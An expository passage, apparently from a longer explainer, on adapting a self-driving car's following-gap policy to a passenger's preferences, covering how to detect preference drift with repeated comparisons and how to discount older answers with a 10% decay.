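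An adapted policy can fail in a new situation even if the user's taste has not changed, so the test comparisons should cover several kinds of situation, with a separate result for each.

Her tastes may also change. She might want 2.6-second gaps in her first week and accept 2.0 seconds once she trusts the car. Li and colleagues exclude changing preferences from their benchmark, and Basu and colleagues asked about preferences in only one session. To detect this, researchers could repeat the same pairs within a session and again a month later. If the passenger gives the same answers 82% of the time within a session but only 65% after a month, her taste has probably changed, because inconsistency alone would lower both figures equally.

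A program can follow such changes by giving older answers less weight. Suppose each new answer reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%. The total weight can never exceed that of ten fresh answers, however many she gives. The car adapts faster when her taste changes, but it gives less weight to useful evidence when her taste stays the same. Engineers can't choose this rate from a single session of twenty answers. They would need to collect repeated answers from people in the tuning group over weeks or months, then test whether the rate works for new users over a similar period.
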